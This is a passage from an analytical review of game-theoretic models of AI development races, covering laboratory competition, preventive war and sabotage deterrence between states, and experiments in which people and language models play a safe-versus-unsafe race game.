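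The division by three comes from the hazard externality, because a laboratory that delays also protects the other two but doesn't count that benefit. The contest accounts for the 2.5 percent. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the externality, the contest, or both.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 75% |
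| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule, with neither | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done after removing the hazard externality. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

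If a full-speed race had a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, this average would fall to 44 percent, and the hazard externality would explain more than half of the gap. If the chance were below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would lead laboratories to spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely should therefore see more free-riding in this race than someone who thinks it is probable. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

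The number of laboratories also affects the risk of catastrophe. Two laboratories would spend 11 percent of their computing power on research and run a 53 percent risk. Four would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and run an 81 percent risk.

### Publishing findings, slowing alone and auditing safety

Gan's most surprising result is that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because one laboratory's research would move all three forward together. Each laboratory would get only a third of the benefit of its own effort, which matches the third of the danger that it takes into account.

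This depends on complete and immediate publication. A laboratory that published late or withheld some findings would regain a head start. Publication would also help foreign rivals. The model treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it also leaves out the danger of someone misusing the published findings.

If one of the three laboratories cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that bound all three.

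Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord doesn't limit research, so each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still make AI safer by persuading laboratories to do more safety research. If all three laboratories raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, although they would also race faster. If they also followed a common rule on capability research, the chance would fall to about 4 percent.

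Gan also argues that laboratories would break a voluntary pledge to slow down. This conclusion is less secure, because the laboratories in the model choose one research share and keep it, so none can punish a rival that breaks its pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can keep two firms at the safe pace without a regulator, if they can see each other's progress soon enough.

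### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is what each player loses in a catastrophe, I is the leader's investment and S is the follower's share of the gains. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

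Suppose π is 0.8, D is 100, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. If V is 25, the leader expects −10 and the follower −20. Leading is better than following whenever V is above 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If D were 1,000, the range would run from 12.5 to 262.5. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe widens the region without deterring the players.

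But this comparison assumes the rival is about to deploy. If neither player deploys, both get 0. The table gives one player's payoff when V is 25 and each has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 0 | −20 |
| Player deploys | −10 | −15 |

This is an assurance game, since a player who expects the rival to wait does best by waiting too. Deploying is better only if the rival's chance of deploying is above two thirds. If D were 1,000, that chance would have to be above 97 percent. A larger shared catastrophe therefore strongly deters a player who is unsure whether the rival will deploy, but not one who is certain it will.

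The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma at higher values of V. When V is 50, a player who deploys alone expects 10, which is better than waiting, but each expects −5 if both try to be first. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma until V reaches 62.5, when deployment begins to benefit the two players jointly.

Other models also find that shared risk can make cooperation easier. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived losses from AGI exceed the advantage of being first, though the countries may still accelerate. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race has begun, when a rival's acceleration is still in doubt. Root (2026) similarly suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial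 General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Overconfidence can undo this. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. In the example where D is 100, the value at which it would rather lead than follow falls from 12.5 to 0. A larger D would make this player more eager to deploy first, because it sees itself as protecting everyone from its rival's mistakes.

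Tan proposes two main remedies. In the first, the leader deposits money that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, or 200 in the example, to align the leader's incentives with the two players' joint interest. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received 40 percent of the gains in the example, neither player would rush to deploy before it was in their joint interest. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to pay for safety research.

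### Which races need an enforcer

Safety and the prize are the same kinds of good in these races as in the one-time races. But the races differ in whether a developer would hold back if it knew its rival would, and that difference determines the remedy.

| Race | Best reply to a rival that holds back | What could stop the race |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, low hazard | Race | A limit from outside, since both firms prefer racing |
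| Fudenberg and Koh, middle hazard, visible progress | Hold back | Confidence that the rival will do the same |
| Fudenberg and Koh, middle hazard, long-hidden progress | Race | Earlier disclosure |
| Gan | Race | A common limit on research |
| Tan, suicide region | Hold back | Confidence that the rival will wait, or a shared prize |

Shared risk can therefore restrain rivals, and free-riding on safety is only part of what overcomes that restraint. Much of the danger comes from the prize, which makes a rival's progress harmful to a developer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, magnifies the hazard externality in Gan's, and makes following worse than leading in Tan's.

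The safety rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the speed limit in Gan's both work because they leave the odds of winning unchanged. But under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader has to let its rival catch up. It can accept this because a lead in their model brings higher profits but never a final victory. If a lead could bring lasting power over the rival, the leader would give up much more by letting it catch up.

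Tan expects this problem to be worst near the end of a race. Reliable monitoring would keep both players calm while AGI was far away. Once monitoring showed that one of them was about to succeed, the other might deploy an unsafe system to avoid being dominated.

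## Bargaining, shifting power and preventive war

A state that sees its rival close to AGI could attack the rival's programme instead of rushing to deploy its own system. Political scientists have studied this kind of choice for decades, and their explanation doesn't depend on free-riding.

### Why rational states fight

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, there is a peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Scholars had often supposed that states go to war when no such bargain exists. Fearon traced wars between rational leaders essentially to private information and commitment problems, either of which can keep the two sides from settling on a bargain.

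Most formal work then concentrated on private information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this explains long wars poorly. Fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war that began from ignorance should soon end in a settlement. Private information also fits some cases poorly. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, give the example of Europe in 1939, when British leaders had few doubts left about what Hitler wanted and fought because they no longer expected him to keep any settlement.

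Powell traces several commitment problems to a large, rapid shift in power. The shift may come from one side growing faster. It may come from the advantage of striking first, because a state that does not attack lets the other side take that advantage. It may also come from the bargain itself, when one side concedes something that is a source of strength. This last case matters for AI because a state that gave up computing power or a technical lead would have less to bargain with next time.

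### When a declining state attacks

A two-period model shows how large the shift in power has to be to cause a preventive war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and tomorrow's prize counts for d times as much as today's. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and tomorrow with a lower probability p'. War reduces each side's payoff by c, and the winner of a war today keeps the prize in both periods.

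If the declining state attacks today, it expects p(1 + d) − c.

If it waits, the most it can get today is the whole prize, which is 1. Tomorrow its rival need only offer enough to prevent a war. That is p' − c, or nothing if a war would cost the declining state more than it could expect to win. The declining state therefore attacks when

p(1 + d) − c > 1 + d·max(p' − c, 0).

Suppose p is 0.7, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, so that attacking is worth 1.23. If p' is 0.5, waiting can be worth as much as 1.36, so the state stays at peace. If p' is 0.1, waiting is worth at most 1, so the state attacks. With these values of p, d and c, the state attacks when p' is below about 0.36.

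The war wastes 0.2. If p' is 0.1, a lasting settlement worth 1.3 to the declining state and 0.6 to its rival would give both more than the 1.23 and 0.47 they expect from fighting. But the declining state can receive only 1 today, so its rival would have to promise it the remaining 0.3 tomorrow. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain, the rival will break such a promise once it is dominant, so the declining state can't believe it.

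When p' is larger than c, the condition becomes

d(p − p') > (1 − p) + c(1 − d).

The left side is what the declining state loses from the shift in power. The right side is mostly 1 − p, the share its rival can still concede today. The rival can compensate for a gradual decline step by step, but if the decline is sudden, even conceding the whole prize may not be enough.

The declining state also has to be fairly strong now for it to attack. In the example, it won't attack if p is below 0.58, however weak it expects to become. Even at p = 0.7, it won't attack if war costs 0.33 or more.

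These limits loosen if leaders expect the new balance of power to last. If "tomorrow" stands for all later periods, each counting for 0.9 times the one before, the future counts for nine times as much as the present. A state with a 0.7 chance of winning now and none later would then accept a war costing up to six times one period's prize. With the original cost of 0.1, it would attack with any chance of winning above 0.11.

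### Would a state attack an AI programme?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI in three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but consider a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than a war to prevent such a monopoly.

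The two-period model suggests a reason. A state that already has AGI may be strong enough to gain from fighting before its lead disappears. A state that is losing the race would have to attack while weaker. But if leaders expect AGI to bring permanent dominance, even a poor chance of success could look worth taking.

The risk of war therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, takes the RAND work to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI (*Import AI 430*). This leaves advisers with an awkward choice, because explaining the technology to policymakers could increase the danger.

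Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons for and against expecting a state to attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leaders in AI are the United States and China. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A race could also aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

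Some of this disagreement is about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon argues in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not give any state a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence. Nobody could test such a system realistically, and the other side could use decoys, isolated computer networks and different ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state can fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to invade. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if the strike were impossible.

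The history of nuclear weapons is the closest test. The United States had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

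The pattern fits the model, in which the expected harm from a war can deter an attack even when the expected shift in power is large. States struck weaker opponents that had no nuclear weapons and held back when a war would have been enormous. This supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for the United States and China. But there are only a handful of cases, and none of the leaders involved expected their rival to gain permanent control of the world.

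### Threatening a rival's AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace, an approach they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. States would expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, by covertly degrading training runs or destroying data centres, so no state would try.

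The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make a similar argument in the bargaining literature. In work introduced by Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they argue that the most dangerous power shifts usually come from deliberate military investment. The threat of war deters investment that everyone can see, but a state that can hide it may gamble, and its rival may attack on suspicion. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

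The two-period example shows how good the detection has to be. Suppose the rising state can secretly start a project that would cut its rival's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.1.

| What the rising state does | Its payoff over both periods |
|---|---|
| Leaves the balance of power alone | 0.67 |
| Starts the project, and its rival finds out and attacks | 0.47 |
| Starts the project and finishes it unseen | 1.21 |

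It holds back only if its chance of being caught in time is above 73 percent. The threat of attack would be even weaker if the attack might fail to stop the project.

Critics doubt that states could reliably detect a rival's progress or successfully attack its AI projects. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misreading could start the war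 the threat was meant to prevent.

Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence in the Cold War worked because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM relies on each side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to critics that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. This distrust gives states a reason to want a deterrent, but it doesn't make MAIM credible.

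In Root's game models, states carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome of a single round is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition helped the three developers at the start of this report, but here retaliation in later rounds can't deter a state that expects to have disarmed its rival by then.

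Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. He proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each keeps up in AI and makes its infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. In the two-period model, resilience lowers the attacker's chance of success, and gradual progress leaves time for compensation. Neither helps much if a single breakthrough does offer complete dominance.

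### Can a leader promise restraint?

If the danger is that nobody believes the leader's promise, the leader could try to make it credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they find two main obstacles.

The first obstacle to a credible promise is the shift in power itself. A leading state can stake money or its reputation on a promise, but the stake must exceed what it could gain by breaking the promise once it is dominant. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefits. Other countries usually punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant state may not need their cooperation.

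The second obstacle is that intentions change. Models of signalling usually assume that a government is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. But governments replace their officials, and power may change the aims of those who remain, so even a sincere promise can fail to reassure other governments.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to carry out the threat. These don't rely on the leader's motives, but the strongest versions require technology that doesn't exist yet. In the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would take both major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs.

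Real adversaries are less certain. They may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it against them. In the two-period example, suppose the declining state's chance of winning either stays at 0.7 or falls to 0.1. It attacks only if it thinks the fall is more than 57 percent likely. If it thought each of the three conditions was 80 percent likely, given the earlier ones, it would put the chance of that fall at 51 percent and wait. A promise that lowers an adversary's fears only slightly can therefore prevent a war.

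AI systems may eventually be better than governments at keeping promises. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that they could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or build successor systems whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could do either. More credible commitments could encourage threats as well as peace.

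### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence exposes states to three dangers: a rival may overtake them, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The four questions have different answers for each danger.

| | Being overtaken | War over shifting power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | Yes. One state's lead is the other's deficit | Yes. The states divide a prize | No. One state's safety leaves no less for the other |
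| Can anyone exclude users? | Yes. A leader can keep much of its advantage | Yes, while a settlement holds | No |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | It helps the rival by about as much as it hurts the restrained state | The rising state would gladly promise restraint, but can't bind itself | Yes. Each state's care protects the other |
| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A quarrel over power | A quarrel over power | A safety rule that binds both cures it |

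Racing to avoid the first danger increases the other two. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. A state could avoid attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't need to race them. It could try to hide the project, which would be very hard at that scale. Its rivals might also hold off if they expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

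Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The table's other two payoffs seem to be misplaced. Once they are corrected, a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 if only its rival races. Holding back is then the better choice if there is more than an 11 percent chance that the rival will too, so verification wouldn't need to be very good.

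Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it put China's chance below 10 percent. If going ahead also carried a 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would rise to about 24 percent, and holding back would be the better choice. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how likely war and loss of control are, and states may disagree about both.

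Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing. They see little sign of it in China's public conduct, and note that the United States has itself loosened controls on chip exports. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

### What each explanation predicts

Free-riding and shifting power predict different effects from the same change.

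| Change | Free-riding on shared safety | Shifting power |
|---|---|---|
| The leader slows down | Everyone is safer, though rivals slow down less | A trailing rival has less reason to attack, but a leader losing its advantage has more |
| More players join | Each ignores more of the danger it creates | An attack on one rival removes less of the threat |
| Progress becomes visible | Restraint is easier to sustain | Visibility can deter a secret project, or reveal the moment to attack |
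| The prize grows | Racing pays more if the winner keeps the prize | War is more likely only if the expected shift is large |

In some race models, a large lead is useful because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in 2024 when he urged the United States to stay well ahead. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. Slowing down would make such a war less likely. In the two-period example, if a slower leader left its rival with a 0.4 chance of winning tomorrow instead of 0.1, the rival would no longer attack. When a challenger is catching up, the leader is the declining state, and the danger is that the leader will attack.

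In race models, adding players usually increases the danger, but the effect on preventive war is less clear. When one state threatens several others, an attack by any of them protects the rest, so each would prefer to leave the attack to another. This is also free-riding, but here it prevents a war. More players also mean more pairs of rivals whose relative strength can shift. The models in this section all have two sides, so they can't show which effect is larger.

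Visible progress helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm can respond when a rival speeds up. Between states, the effect depends on what becomes visible. In the 2025 RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and transparent race could be safer than a long period in which states guess at each other's abilities. But clear evidence that a rival will soon be dominant can motivate a preventive attack.

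Inspections can also reveal military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that this makes AI poorly suited to traditional arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about monitoring superintelligence projects, which would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They admit that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

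A larger prize makes a costly war easier to justify. If a war costs 1, a state whose chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.1 stays at peace when the prize is worth 1 in each period, but attacks when it is worth 4. If its chance will fall only to 0.5, no prize is large enough to make it attack. Limiting sudden shifts in power could therefore prevent a war even if AI became extremely valuable, but it would do little about a race between companies for the profits.

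### Agreeing on terms and enforcing them

The commons and bargaining explanations can both apply to the same agreement. Scholars of international cooperation long argued over whether the main obstacle was cheating or the fear that a rival would gain more. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replied that on almost every issue states must also agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that this bargaining problem interacts with the enforcement problem. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms.

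Suppose two states each get 2 a year while they race. A speed limit would be worth 10 a year in total, with terms that give one state 6 and the other 4. Their dealings have the same chance of continuing each year and last T years on average.

The state with the worse terms could cheat, getting 7 for one year and then 2 a year once the agreement collapses. Keeping the agreement is better if T is above 2.5. Before signing, the same state could refuse for a year, get 2, and hope that its rival then accepts the worse terms. If it expects this to work, refusing is better whenever T is above 2. So if T is high enough for both states to keep the agreement, each also has a reason to delay signing it, and they keep racing in the meantime.

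In a real AI agreement, states would have to negotiate whose lead the limit preserves and how much each side lets the other inspect. A state that expected to be stronger next year would be especially tempted to delay agreeing. Inspections and penalties could stop cheating once the limit was in force, but they wouldn't settle these terms. A state that feared for its survival might refuse a limit that left its rival permanently ahead, even if it was certain that its rival would comply.

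## Experiments that put people and language models in an AI race

The models of racing and war assume that players work out their best choices, or at least copy whatever succeeds. Experiments can show what people do when they play such games for real money. Researchers have run an AI race game with human players and then with language models. Older experiments, designed with climate change in mind, expose groups to a shared threat, and others test bargaining under shifting power.

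### A race between two people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw the result. The rules are adapted from the race model by Han and colleagues.

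- A Safe move advances a company by 1 step, and an Unsafe move by 1.5.
- Each player earns 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races last nine rounds on average.
- The player who has advanced further wins 100 units, worth £2. If they tie, they split the prize.
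- A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

The loser never risks the setback, and if the players tie, each faces that risk separately. The table shows a player's expected total earnings if each player sticks to one choice in every round.

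| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who both choose Safe, so the game is not a social dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in an assurance game.

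But mutual safety is fragile because players can change their choice from round to round. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

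### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to help predict Unsafe moves.

The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices among the gambles didn't significantly predict their choices in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han added a version with a 10 percent risk after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The increase was statistically significant but fairly small, given that the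 risk was six to nine times lower.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. These results are exploratory, so they need a new experiment to confirm them.

The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed analysis, a rival's Unsafe move would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others, the effect was about half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That adjustment may remove some real copying, though, because two players who copy each other end up behaving alike.

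The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step further behind was somewhat more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

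A player who is behind might also choose Unsafe because of the game's rules. An Unsafe move pays 1.4 more than a Safe one in every round, whatever the rival does, and only a winner can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose can collect the extra money with little risk of a setback. A real company that is far behind may also have little to lose, but it could still harm its customers or face a lawsuit.

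Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Measuring that would have required some participants to develop the technology alone, with the same payoffs and the same chance of a setback.

### A contest more than a commons

When a player chooses Unsafe in this game, the rival may lose the prize and earn 0.6 instead of 1 in that round, but a setback destroys only the winner's own earnings. The game therefore has no hazard externality, and neither does the model by Han and colleagues. It tests how people behave in a contest where winning is risky.

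This is still relevant to companies. In Gan's model, the contest accounts for most of the difference between the race and a common rule when catastrophe is likely. If people in a contest copy one another's risk-taking even when an accident hurts only the person who caused it, companies may do the same with a product that could ruin only its maker. Better information about a rival's safety practices could then help or hurt, depending on what it reveals.

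But the experiment can't show whether companies free-ride on shared safety, because it doesn't include any. It also can't show how they would respond to a catastrophe that hits winners and losers alike. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of such a catastrophe lets two rivals hold back.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports the language-model version of the experiment, which Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played two-player races, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, average Unsafe rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

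The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves at each level of risk for people and for the five models with published results. The human figures exclude the first round.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
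| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, but it did so almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

Two players who choose Unsafe equally often can also follow very different rules. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, the closest average to the human one, but its rival's last move was little help in predicting what it would do next. For people, the rival's last move was by far the most useful predictor. It was about as useful for predicting Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe only 22 percent of the time.

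People also varied much more than most of the models. An algorithm that groups similar sequences of moves found eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two of the patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent an industry could therefore miss the unusually reckless company that sets off a race.

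### Can the models follow the game?

A language model can pick a legal move without understanding its position. The researchers therefore tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could remember the rules, keep track of the race and calculate the payoffs.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Looking up the payoffs for one round | 100% |
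| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current position | 37% |
| Updating the position after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen could recall the rules but often couldn't apply them over several rounds. Its moves also depended on how the researchers described the game. When they described it as a technology race, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk. Under other descriptions with the same rules, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time.

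Qwen wasn't one of the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable, so its failures don't show that those models misunderstood the game. The researchers didn't publish the same test for the seven, so it's unclear how far their moves reflect calculation. Claude Opus 5's sharp response to risk looks like calculation, but a simple rule such as "choose Safe when the stated risk is high" would also produce it.

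Instructions had a much larger effect than any risk preference measured in people. When the researchers told models to be more or less cautious about risk, results under the most and least cautious instructions differed by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company let a language model make such decisions, the model's behaviour could depend mainly on what the company told it to value.

### Races with three to five models

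The human experiment used only pairs, so it can't test the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous. The language-model version included races with three, four and five players, but only for two of the models.

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither language model took steadily more risk as the number of players grew. This isn't strong evidence against the race models, because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, group size and level of risk, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer.

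A player's position in the race had no consistent effect either. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was first or tied for first. When the researchers told it to be bold, it took more risk when it was ahead than when it was behind. But this may be because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer them tend to end up in front. The same problem affects the human data, where winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

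### Groups that lose together

In the collective-risk experiments, each player's contribution protects the whole group. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the original game. Six people start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player gives €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent.

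If all six give €2 in every round, they reach the target and keep €20 each. If nobody gives anything, each can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €4 when it is 90 percent. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off on average than giving nothing only when the risk is 90 percent.

Most groups failed to reach the target. Even when the risk of loss was 90 percent, only about half succeeded, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the experiment with equal and unequal starting sums. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they contributed nearly enough and still faced the loss.

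When the risk of loss is 90 percent, the game contains an assurance game. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth does best to give €20 too, because giving nothing would leave only a 10 percent chance of keeping the €40. But if the others give €24 each, the sixth can give nothing and keep the full €40. Every player wants the group to reach the target but would like the others to pay more of the cost.

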